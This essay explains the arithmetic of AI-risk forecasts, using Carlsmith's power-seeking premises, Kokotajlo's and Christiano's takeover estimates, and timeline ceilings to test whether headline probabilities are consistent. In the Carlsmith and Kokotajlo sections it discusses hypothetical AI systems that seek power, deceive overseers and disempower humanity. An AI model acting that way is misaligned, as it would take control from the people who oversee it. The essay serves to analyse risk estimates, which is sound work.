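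Kokotajlo's headline number is 70%. Hamamoto reports that he gives Plan D a 30% chance and thinks the chance of avoiding takeover under it is 10%. Plan D therefore contributes 0.30 × 90%, or 27 of the 70 points. The other 43 points must come from the remaining 70% of futures, so the average risk in those futures has to be 43/70, or 61%. He puts the risk under Plan C at roughly 70%, and the authors' individual estimates of the risk under Plan A are 19–30%. Depending on the weights he gives those two plans, the average risk across Plan B, Plan C+ and "Other" has to be between 60% and 75%. That is quite believable for someone with his views, so this more detailed check gives no reason to suspect a contradiction either.

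If every author puts the risk of takeover under Plan A at 19% or more, Kokotajlo's 15% for total catastrophe is too low to include every takeover. He may mean something worse than takeover, or he may have been speaking imprecisely. Or the 15% may apply only if the plan is carried out, while the 19–30% may also cover failed attempts to carry it out.

The same label can refer to different scenarios, even when one person uses it. Greenblatt, who is also an author of *AI 2040*, gave 7% for "Plan A" in 2025, and its authors gave 19–30% in 2026. These figures would contradict each other only if he still held the first one and both plans came with the same conditions. The conditions may not be the same, because his 2025 version assumes ten years of extensive investment in safety, whereas Lifland's comparison assumes that the plan is attempted from 2029, however successfully.

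Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates. Their average also shouldn't be taken too literally, because they are medians over the different ways a government might carry out each plan, and the law of total probability applies to means. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of carrying out a plan well, with a 10% risk of takeover, and a 40% chance of botching it, with a 90% risk. The median risk is 10%, but the probability of takeover under the plan is 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 90%, or 42%.

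### Christiano's world without effort

Christiano's 22% for AI takeover in 2023 allowed for the efforts people would make to prevent it. In the discussion of his estimates he added that with no policy effort whatsoever he would perhaps give 50%. The two figures look far apart, but they can contradict each other only if he thinks "no effort" is quite likely. Let n be its probability and r the risk of takeover if people do make an effort:

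0.22 = n × 0.50 + (1 − n) × r.

If n is 10%, r is 19%. If n is 30%, r is 10%. At 44%, the "no effort" scenario accounts for the whole 22% and r is zero, so any higher n would contradict his estimates. Values of n that high are implausible because AI companies already spend something on safety. His 22% is effectively his estimate for a world that makes some effort.

He soon corrected the comparison, saying that the 50% was for takeover by AI systems that humans build and that the matching overall figure was his 15%, not his 22%. That lowers the limit on n to 0.15 / 0.50, or 30%, which is still far higher than he needs.

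The bigger difficulty is what "no effort" means. Christiano thought it hard to separate voluntary measures from government regulation, and he called the resulting ambiguity "pretty serious". He imagined a world that passes no new laws against AI, but where developers still sell AI to armies and police forces, who use it to win wars and enforce the law. Companies in that world might also fix the problem because they want a product that works. If people went on making no effort indefinitely, he would expect takeover eventually, with a probability of perhaps 80–90% provided nothing else went wrong first. His estimate for "no effort" could therefore be 50% or 85%, depending on how long the neglect lasts. He doubted that the scenario was "a fully coherent counterfactual", which is a criticism of the question rather than an admission that his credences were incoherent.

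A reader in the same discussion gave 95% or more for catastrophe if governance is "non-existent or mostly ineffective". He turned out to mean that whatever measures people try are insufficient for the actual danger. That condition makes catastrophe likely almost by definition, because if the measures fall short of what was needed, humanity avoids disaster only by luck. Someone could accept that 95% and still share Christiano's headline of 22%, as long as she gave insufficient measures about a 23% chance and thought sufficient ones would remove the risk. Christiano thought that his 50% and the reader's 95% reflected a real disagreement about whether takeover is the default, and he was probably right, but the two numbers alone don't establish it.

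### A slowdown that happens and a slowdown someone brings about

"The risk is 10% if there is a slowdown" can be an ordinary conditional probability, meaning that 10% of the futures in which a slowdown happens end in catastrophe. It can also be a claim about intervention, meaning that the risk would be 10% if somebody brought a slowdown about, whatever the world is otherwise like. With D for catastrophe and S for a slowdown, researchers on causation write the first as P(D|S) and the second as P(D|do(S)). The law of total probability holds for P(D|S) but not, in general, for P(D|do(S)).

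The two come apart when something causes the slowdown and also tells us about the danger. A frightening incident is the obvious candidate. Imagine that an AI system does something alarming but containable, and governments react by slowing development. Incidents like that are more common where AI is visibly dangerous. Here are 1,000 equally likely futures:

| Kind of world | Futures | Of which slow down | Catastrophe with a slowdown? | Catastrophe without one? |
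|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible danger that extra time can fix | 300 | 250 | no | yes |
| Hidden danger that extra time can't fix | 100 | 10 | yes | yes |
| No serious danger | 600 | 40 | no | no |

A slowdown happens in 300 of the 1,000 futures, or 30%. Catastrophe happens in 150 futures, made up of the 50 visibly dangerous ones that fail to slow down and all 100 with a hidden danger, so the headline probability is 15%. If a slowdown were imposed in every future, catastrophe would happen only in the 100 with a hidden danger, or 10%. If every slowdown were prevented, it would happen in 400, or 40%.

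A forecaster with this picture in mind could therefore say, without contradicting herself, that a slowdown is 30% likely and catastrophe is 15% likely, but that catastrophe would be 10% likely if we made a slowdown happen and 40% likely if we prevented one. The example forecaster gave the same four numbers, but she did contradict herself, because her 10% and 40% were ordinary conditional probabilities. Her overall probability of catastrophe should therefore have equaled their average weighted by the chance of a slowdown, which is 31%, rather than the 15% she gave.

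The critic wrongly applies the 40% to futures that just happen not to have a slowdown. In 560 of those 700 futures, there is no slowdown because there is no serious danger and nobody gets a fright. The ordinary conditional probabilities of catastrophe are 10/300, or about 3%, with a slowdown and 140/700, or 20%, without one. Weighted by 30% and 70%, they must average to the overall 15%.

If the example is changed so that a slowdown prevents catastrophe in only 40% of the visibly dangerous worlds, news of a slowdown becomes bad news. Catastrophe is then 53% likely among futures with a slowdown (160 of 300) and 20% likely among those without one. Imposing a slowdown everywhere would still lower the risk from 40% to 28%. So a forecaster can consistently believe that slowing down would make us safer and still be more worried on hearing that governments had slowed down. Scott Alexander, by contrast,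 thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that are going well anyway, so for him news of a pause would be reassuring even if the pause did nothing.

Plan A mixes the two kinds of condition. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that, in the scenario, a series of alarming episodes convinces the US government that the situation is spiraling out of control, and it then offers China a deal. That resembles the slowdown after an incident. But the scenario also makes America wise and foresighted "by narrative fiat", which is an intervention, while other countries have to behave believably. If a deal like this happened, it would be evidence that the danger had become obvious, that the American government was unusually competent and that China was willing. A deal imposed on the present world would not be evidence of any of these.

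Kokotajlo's 15% could be either kind of estimate. If it is for an imposed deal, the 73–84% doesn't strictly follow, but the wider limits of 62.5% and 87.5% do, because they hold whatever the risk is in futures where the plan happens. The plan-by-plan comparison is less reliable because Lifland's estimates assume an intervention, in which somebody attempts each plan from 2029, while the authors' odds concern which plan will actually happen. A small mismatch between a sum that combines the two and a headline number would not be evidence of incoherence.

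The upper limit on the probability of Christiano's "no effort" world rises for the same reason. If his 50% is the risk our world would face with all the effort removed, rather than the risk in worlds where people happen to make none, "no effort" can have a probability of up to 72% without contradicting his 22%. This is possible because the worlds where people make no effort might mostly be ones where none was needed.

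### Conditional forecasts in a study of disagreement

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute collected both conditional and unconditional forecasts from the same 22 people, who disagreed about AI. The concerned group consisted of experts in the field, and the skeptical group consisted mainly of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%.

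The participants then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. For each candidate question, the researchers needed the forecaster's probability of a "yes" and their probability of catastrophe given a "yes". Together with the headline probability, these determine the probability of catastrophe given a "no". The forecaster is conditioning on an answer they would learn, not one that someone would impose, so the law of total probability applies without the complication about causes.

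One of the strongest questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. It is hard to do better partly because a forecaster's headline probability can't be lower than the probability of a "yes" times the risk given a "yes". If a skeptic's headline probability is 0.12% and she gives some alarming development a 10% chance, she can put the risk after it at no more than 1.2%. For the development to raise her estimate to the concerned group's 20%, she must have thought it at most 0.6% likely.

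## Comparing the headline number with a chain of steps and the odds of alignment success

Instead of dividing the future into scenarios, many forecasters list the steps that lead to catastrophe, give each a probability and multiply. The method applies P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) repeatedly. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

A forecaster has to estimate each step's probability as if all the earlier steps have happened, because steps often share a cause. Suppose she gives 50% to companies ignoring a serious AI accident and 50% to governments ignoring it. A country whose companies ignore such an accident probably has a government that does too, so she might put the second step at 80% given the first. The probability of both is then 40%, rather than the 25% she would get by multiplying her original numbers.

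The product is the probability of catastrophe by one route. A headline estimate that covers every route can't be lower than the product, but it can be higher by whatever probability the other routes add.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of steps is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he was at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it no longer controls. Its premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

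| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
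| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thinks the fourth premise is much more likely if the second and third are true, because the world is then probably building systems that are dangerous but tempting to use. He gives the fifth only 40% because the $1 trillion in damage assumed in the fourth is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the end of human control.

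He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as those in which AI empowers the wrong people. A forecaster could therefore accept all six of his numbers and still give a headline probability of 15% for AI catastrophe of any kind.

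As a cross-check, Carlsmith also gave a version with three premises: the systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). He describes both results as about 5%, but the exact products are 4.6% for the short version and 5.1% for the long one. The short version should be at least as probable as the long one, because its three premises hold in any future where all six do. Raising its last number from 20% to 23% would remove the inconsistency. Carlsmith had warned that small differences were noise, and a half-point gap between products of such round numbers is no reason to doubt him.

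### The revision to above 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his probabilities had shifted and his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new numbers for the premises in the note, and according to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that reuses his model, he doesn't seem to have published any.

To go from 5.1% to 10%, the product has to grow by a factor of about 1.95. Raising either the first or fourth premise to 100% would multiply it by only 1.54, and the second and sixth have even less room to rise. Only the third premise (alignment is much harder) or the fifth (the damage grows into disempowerment) could have produced the change alone, by rising from 40% to about 78%.

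Several small changes would also double Carlsmith's headline number. If the first five premises rise to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, and the sixth stays at 95%, the product is 10%, although no premise moves by more than 11 points. Part of the rise might also come from routes outside the six premises, since one version of the note refers to power-seeking AI in general. A reader can't tell from the new total alone whether Carlsmith had become more worried about timelines, alignment or society's response.

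### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities, and Carlsmith listed the responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The reviewers included the forecaster Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and later compared the plans in *AI 2040*. Later the forecasting company Good Judgment collected answers from 21 superforecasters. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, gave his numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

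| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 6–7%, any power-seeking AI |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 35–40%, any AI-caused catastrophe |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | above 77% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1%, all six premises true |

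All three people's direct estimates are higher than their products, as they should be. Lifland's extra 5–10 points cover AI catastrophes that don't follow the six steps.

Soares departs furthest from his own arithmetic. He first tried the version with three premises and got 85% × 95% × 95%, or 77%. He then correctly guessed that six premises would give him a lower number. Both versions contain the premise that safe systems are much harder to build, which he gave 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. Assuming strong incentives shouldn't have changed his answer, since he was already certain of them. Rounding could just about explain the difference, because he was choosing numbers off the cuff to the nearest 5%. Soares blames the method. He thinks his conditional probabilities would drift upward if he thought about them longer, and he says his real estimate is higher than either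 product.

The superforecasters' direct estimate is about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. This doesn't show that any of them was incoherent, because the product of a group's medians or averages can differ from the median or average of its members' products. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 90% each and another gives them 10% each. If both multiply correctly, they get 81% and 1%, which average 41%. But the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%.

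The same problem affects a survey in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which asked 42 people for the probability of each step in a modified version of Carlsmith's list, and then for the overall probability that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average probabilities for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The essay treats the similarity as a sign that people's answers were internally consistent, but a group of wildly inconsistent people could produce similar figures. The gaps aren't evidence that the respondents were inconsistent, either.

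### Why a 70% chance of alignment success isn't a 30% chance of doom

Many people skip the chain and subtract the chance that alignment succeeds from 100%. This leaves out most of the calculation. Let B mean that somebody builds the dangerous kind of system before the deadline, F that alignment fails, and D catastrophe. Then

P(D) = P(B) × P(F|B) × P(D|B and F)
 + P(B) × P(not-F|B) × P(D|B and not-F)
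 + P(not-B) × P(D|not-B).

The first line covers catastrophe through failed alignment. The second covers disasters with aligned AI, and the third covers AI catastrophes without any such system, for example a virus designed with weaker AI.

Take a forecaster who gives alignment a 70% chance of success if the systems are built. Suppose she also gives 80% to their being built, 50% to catastrophe if alignment fails, 10% if it succeeds, and 2% if nobody builds them. Her headline should be

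0.80 × 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.12 + 0.056 + 0.004 = 18%.

Subtracting a 70% chance of alignment success from 100% gives a 30% chance of catastrophe. This shortcut is guaranteed to be right only if the systems are certain to be built, alignment failure always leads to catastrophe, and nothing else causes one. Under other assumptions, the same 70% could be consistent with a headline probability of 5% or 60%.

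The reviews show how inaccurate the shortcut can be. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 60% chance that his third premise was false, meaning that safe systems would not be much harder to build. A reader who took this as the odds of alignment success would conclude that he gave a 40% chance of doom, eight times the 5% he got by multiplying through all his premises. The superforecasters gave that premise a 58% chance of being true, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, but gave the whole chain only 1%. They thought society would probably stop the damage well before humanity lost control.

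"Success" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that one company finds a method that works or that nobody ever deploys a dangerous system. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of aligning their systems, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Developers who share methods will tend to succeed or fail together, which brings that chance closer to 95%. Lifland made a related complaint about Carlsmith's chain. He thought it encouraged readers to ask whether some particular system would disempower humanity, when the harder task is to reach a situation in which no actor deploys such a system.

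The odds of alignment success do limit how much of the headline number can come from alignment failure. If a forecaster gives alignment success a 70% chance, alignment failure can contribute at most 30 percentage points, even if she is certain that the systems will be built. If her headline number is 50%, at least 20 points must come from elsewhere. If she also believes that aligned AI is perfectly safe and that weaker AI can't cause a catastrophe, her numbers contradict each other.

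### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, calls this way of estimating the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage, or about a 2% chance of passing all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Silver's figures implied only 0.50 × 0.50, or 25%, for the two stages that remained.

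Yudkowsky sees three faults in such estimates. People don't properly condition each step's probability on the earlier steps, and even those who try struggle to imagine how much their views would change if those steps happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely.

The first fault alone can account for numbers like Silver's. Imagine a 20% chance that a candidate is much stronger than he looks. If he is, he passes each stage with a probability of 90%, and if he isn't, 40%. Seen from the start, each stage has a probability of 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 40%, or 50%, exactly as Silver had it. But passing one stage is evidence that he is strong, so the later stages become more likely. The probability of passing all six is

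0.20 × 0.90⁶ + 0.80 × 0.40⁶ = 11%,

about seven times the 1.6% that six factors of 50% give. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to what the markets said. There is nothing wrong with the multiplication rule here. The correct factors start at 50% and rise to 87%, and someone who enters 50% every time is multiplying the wrong numbers.

Trump's success doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate in August 2015, since unlikely things happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, concedes this and calls the fallacy only "purported". It says Silver probably erred in the odds he implied for the last two stages once Trump had passed the first four. Yudkowsky goes further and calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

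He also accused the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the fallacy over a long chain of estimates about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. This was reasonable, because one famous miss is little evidence of how often chains go wrong.

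Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% came from the number of steps in his argument. He argued that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50% and end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, with Carlsmith's 5% in between. Soares thought that after one or two surprising steps had come true, the later probabilities should become extreme, because whatever caused the first surprises would probably cause the rest.

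Carlsmith had listed these biases in his report and accepted that they might remain. He argues in his defense that a short argument can also bias an estimate, because it can hide how many things need to go wrong. Some outcomes really do require many things, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", which a good list of steps shows without exaggerating. For AI, he regards three steps as close to the minimum, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail.

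He also doubted that his steps were as closely related as Soares suggested. How hard alignment is doesn't obviously depend on when AI arrives or how competently governments respond. The best common cause he could think of was that "Eliezer is right about stuff", meaning that if Yudkowsky was right about one step, he was more likely to be right about the others.

If the number of steps had determined Carlsmith's answer, his three-premise version should have given a much higher probability, but it gave 4.6%. This is only weak evidence in his favor, because he wrote the short version after getting used to the long one and was trying to keep them consistent.

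Soares proposed a better test, building a chain for survival too. Suppose humanity needs three things to survive, which are at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). These invented numbers are as moderate as the ones in Carlsmith's chain, but they give only a 22.5% chance of survival. A forecaster who accepted these numbers and agreed that humanity needs all three would have to put doom at 77.5% or more, which conflicts with a headline number of 5%.

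Carlsmith answered that humanity doesn't strictly need all three. It might survive with less time, or with a less competent research culture if the problem is easy. If so, the 22.5% is no longer an upper limit on the chance of survival, and the contradiction disappears. Likewise, if catastrophe can happen even when some premises in his own chain are false, his 5% is a minimum, as he says in the report. He and Soares disagree about how far above that minimum the headline number should be. Carlsmith doubted that routes outside his premises made up more than half the risk from power-seeking AI, which would put the total at no more than about 10% on his 2021 numbers.

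Soares makes a good case that chains of steps tempt people into low numbers, but this can't explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77%. Soares says that the two of them disagree about AI, and he gives 95% to the same premise about the difficulty of alignment that Carlsmith gives 35%. Adding up routes instead of multiplying steps can also tempt people into high numbers. A writer who lists ten separate routes to catastrophe and gives each a modest-looking 5% has reached 50%.

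### Uncertain inputs and the 1.6% estimate

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a headline figure of about 1.6%, far below the averages in its own survey. It borrows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed. The method gives each step a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one, then examines the spread of their products. Because one low value makes the whole product low, low products are common and high ones are rare. The essay concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, that "means are misleading", and that people concerned about AI systematically overestimate the danger.

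A small example shows what is right about this. Imagine three steps, and suppose that for each one the evidence leaves us unsure whether its probability is 10% or 90%, with even odds and no connection between the steps. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Combination | How many of the eight | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps at 90% | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two at 90%, one at 10% | 3 | 8.1% |
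| One at 90%, two at 10% | 3 | 0.9% |
| All three at 10% | 1 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 9% in seven of the eight cases. The median is 4.5%. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the eight risks together and taking the eighth root, is 2.7%. The arithmetic mean is 12.5%, the same result we get if we set each step to its average of 50% and multiply.

A forecaster in this position should have a credence of 12.5%, because each combination is a scenario and, by the law of total probability, her credence should be the average of the probabilities of catastrophe across them. Of 8,000 equally likely futures, 1,000 belong to each combination, and catastrophe happens in 729 + 3 × 81 + 3 × 9 + 1 = 1,000 of them. A headline number of 2.7% would mean that catastrophe happens in only 216 of the 8,000 futures.

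The median is the level of risk that we are as likely to be above as below, which is different from the overall chance of catastrophe. It can be true both that we probably live in a low-risk world and that the chance of catastrophe is 12.5%, because almost three-quarters of the catastrophes come from the one combination in which everything is dangerous. The geometric mean is the typical size of the risk on a multiplicative scale. Very small values affect it greatly, and if one of the eight risks were zero, it would be zero whatever the others were. It can reasonably be used to combine different people's opinions, but it isn't the probability that follows from one person's uncertainty about the inputs.

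Uncertainty about the steps is therefore no reason to lower a headline number that was already an average, and it can even be a reason to raise one. If the three steps in the example are equally likely to be all at 90% or all at 10%, the mean risk is (72.9% + 0.1%) / 2, or 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% that comes from multiplying their averages. The same effect gave the imaginary candidate an overall chance of 11% across six stages averaging 50%.

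The essay's advice still holds despite this objection. If most of the danger is concentrated in a minority of possible worlds, it makes sense to spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in, for instance by studying whether alignment will be easy. But it doesn't follow that people overestimate the risk, because a person whose headline number is 12.5% in the example has made no mistake.

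### A chain that gives 37.5% and a headline of 3.38%

In June 2025 a blogger worked through eleven claims that would each block the usual argument for AI doom, such as that AI won't be a physical threat or that the alignment of superintelligence is tractable. He got the list from Liron Shapira, the host of a debate show about AI risk, and gave probabilities to the claims. Together they implied a 37.5% chance of doom. His headline was 3.38%. (Another copy of the post has 30.6% and 2.76%.)

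If both figures were the same kind of estimate, they would contradict each other flatly, since a headline can't be lower than the product of a chain that ends in doom. But he presented the first as his inside view and the second as his all-things-considered estimate. To get from one to the other, he multiplied by three numbers that he called Bayes factors:

- 0.75, because earlier predictions of humanity's doom had failed
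- 0.2, because superforecasters thought the risk was very low
- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials were behaving as if there were little danger

Their product is 0.09, and 37.5% × 0.09 is 3.38%.

This step mistakenly multiplies the probability by Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, and it should multiply the odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.375 / 0.625, or 0.6. Multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. So even if all three factors were right and independent, his headline number should have been about 1.5 times as high.

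A year later he decided that using these factors had been "completely wrong". He now thought that the failure of past prophecies told him little, partly because nobody would be around to record a success, and that he had trusted developers and officials too much. He kept the superforecasters but gave them a weight of 60% in an ordinary average. His chain had risen to 42.22%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.88%, so his new headline was

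0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

The 0.88% is the probability of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't quite the event he was estimating. He lowered his total out of deference to others, but his eleven probabilities still give 42.22%, so he also has to change at least one of them, and he doesn't say which.

His headline probability rose fivefold, while the probability from his chain of steps rose by less than five percentage points. With the old factors, the new chain would have produced a headline probability of 3.8%.

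## Comparing the headline number with AI timelines

Carlsmith's first premise is that APS systems will become possible and affordable by 2070, and he gave it a 65% chance. The catastrophe he describes requires such systems, so the product of his six probabilities could not have exceeded 65%, however pessimistic he was about alignment. If the danger also depends on when the systems arrive, the headline number is an average of the risks at different arrival dates, and it should usually change when the timeline does.

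### The date ceiling

Suppose a catastrophe requires AI of a certain kind. It can't happen by a given year unless that AI has arrived by then, so

P(catastrophe by year T) ≤ P(that AI arrives by year T).

Marcus Williams gives a 70% probability of human extinction within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Anyone who shares that forecast must also give at least a 70% probability, under the same assumption, to AI capable of killing everyone arriving in that time. Most forecasters give catastrophe a much lower probability than they give such AI arriving by the same date, because the AI also needs time to do the damage and may never do it.

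The ceiling on a forecaster's headline number comes from her timeline for the weakest AI that could cause the catastrophe, but forecasters publish timelines for many milestones. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several things people may be counting down to, including AI with a particular ability, AI taking over AI research, the point of no return, a visible takeover and everyone's death. If a forecaster thinks a narrow biological model could help someone kill most of humanity, her timeline for AI that can do all office work puts no ceiling on her headline number.

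The estimates being compared also need the same deadline. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports two of Christiano's recent estimates. If nobody slows down, he gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If companies press ahead as fast as they can, he gives a 50% chance that things end disastrously. Over the same period, a disaster can't be more probable than the AI that causes it. These estimates are still consistent because the 50% has no one-year deadline, so superintelligence could arrive in year three and the disaster in year four.

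Christiano's probability of a takeover by superintelligence within the year can be at most about 33%. If his 50% applied equally to superintelligence that arrives this soon, the probability would be 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%, though he hasn't given that number. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster in six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. The 33% may not limit the probability of such a disaster, since weaker AI might be enough to kill many people.

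Nor can a reader conclude that Christiano's headline has risen from 22% to 50% since 2023, because only the 50% assumes that companies race.

### Averaging over arrival dates

The second constraint is the law of total probability, with arrival dates as the scenarios:

P(D) = P(early) × P(D|early) + P(middle) × P(D|middle) + P(late or never) × P(D|late or never).

Suppose a forecaster thinks that powerful AI will probably arrive before 2030 and that early arrival is the most dangerous. She then reads new research and expects AI to arrive later than she had thought, but she doesn't change her estimate of the risk for each arrival period.

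| Arrival of powerful AI | Risk of catastrophe | Old timeline | Old contribution | New timeline | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 50% | 50% | 25 points | 20% | 10 points |
| In the 2030s | 25% | 30% | 7.5 points | 40% | 10 points |
| Later or never | 10% | 20% | 2 points | 40% | 4 points |
| Total | | 100% | 34.5% | 100% | 24% |

Her headline number should fall from 34.5% to 24%. If she still says 34.5%, at least one of the risks must have risen. Raising only the first risk can't make up the difference, because it would have to reach (34.5 − 10 − 4) / 0.20, or 102.5%. She could instead roughly double the risk for the 2030s to about 51%, raise the risk for "later or never" from 10% to about 36%, or raise all three risks in proportion, to about 72%, 36% and 14%.

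She may have a good reason for doing so. Perhaps the research that pushed back her timeline also convinced her that companies will need a new kind of AI that nobody knows how to inspect. But she can't consistently say all of the following: that powerful AI now looks further off, that her view of the danger at each date hasn't changed, and that her headline number is still 34.5%.

A critic has to be careful here too, because the periods are wide, and the risk for a period can change without any change in her opinion of the risk at any particular date. "Later or never" might at first have been split evenly between "later", with a risk of 20%, and "never", with a risk of zero, which averages to 10%. If the added 20 points all go to "later", it makes up three-quarters of the mixture, the average risk rises to 15%, and the total is 26%.

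If a forecaster thinks the risk is the same whenever powerful AI arrives, her timeline doesn't affect a headline probability with no deadline, but it can affect one with a short deadline. In the example, the probability that powerful AI arrives before 2030 and eventually leads to catastrophe falls from 25% to 10%, so the probability that it causes a catastrophe before 2030 can now be at most 10%. Two forecasters whose headlines have different deadlines can therefore revise their timelines in the same way and both be right, even if one changes her headline a lot and the other doesn't change hers.

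The averaging is easy when forecasters state their timelines as quartiles. Scott Alexander's quartiles for AGI, which are 2027, 2034 and 2045, divide the future into four equally likely parts, the last being "after 2045 or never". The risks in the four parts have to average his p(doom) of 20%. If he put the risk from AGI that arrives by 2027 at 50%, the other three risks would have to average 10%, and if he put it at 80%, they would all have to be zero.

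### Kokotajlo's objection to Carlsmith's 5%

Daniel Kokotajlo used an argument of this kind against Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070. One premise of his proposed sanity check was that doom would be at least 50% likely if APS systems became possible and affordable by 2035.

Carlsmith's 5% has to include every catastrophe that follows from an early arrival. If w is the probability of arrival by 2035, Kokotajlo's premise requires

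0.05 ≥ w × 0.50,

so w can be at most 10%. Even that would leave no risk at all for the systems that arrive between 2036 and 2070. If those later arrivals carried a 4% risk, about half of Carlsmith's average for arrival by 2070, w could be only about 5%. Anyone who accepted Kokotajlo's premise and thought that arrival by 2035 was a serious possibility would therefore have to give up the 5%.

Carlsmith agreed that estimating the probability of doom by different dates, and for different speeds of AI progress, can be a helpful consistency check. But he didn't think it was clear that doom would be at least 50% likely if the relevant AI systems arrived by 2035. He put the chance of disempowerment at about 10% once the systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, from his third, fourth and fifth premises). He didn't find that estimate obviously overconfident,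 though he took some objections to it seriously.

Kokotajlo replied by summarizing the case for the 10% as he understood it. The systems probably won't try to deceive us, and if they do, we will probably notice. Companies won't deploy systems that might be misaligned, because earlier accidents will have frightened them. If they deploy some anyway, the damage will probably be limited. He thought this implausible if everything happens by 2035, for several reasons:

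- There would be fewer "warning shots", meaning accidents serious enough to alarm people but not to end human control. He would argue for none.
- Prestigious people would have less time to start taking the risk seriously, and institutions would be about as incompetent as they are now. His evidence was the response to COVID.
- Progress beyond human level would probably be fast, because if scaling up produced the first dangerous systems so soon, scaling up a bit more would produce much stronger ones. Policymakers would have less time to react, and overseers less time to study the systems.
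- Any warning shots would lead to patches and a partisan shouting match, which might delay doom for a bit.

He conceded that an early date makes AI systems more able to deceive or disempower people, but not more likely to deceive them or more willing to disempower them.

Carlsmith gave four points of disagreement. He was less convinced that alignment would be hard, since training strongly against any observable power-seeking, for instance, might help a lot. He doubted that misaligned systems would be attractive to deploy. He didn't think the arrival of APS systems by 2035 meant a fast takeoff, since a method that produces some APS systems might not scale quickly to systems far better than humans at every task. And he was more optimistic about humanity's ability to prevent a complete loss of control, partly because he expected warning shots both before and after 2035.

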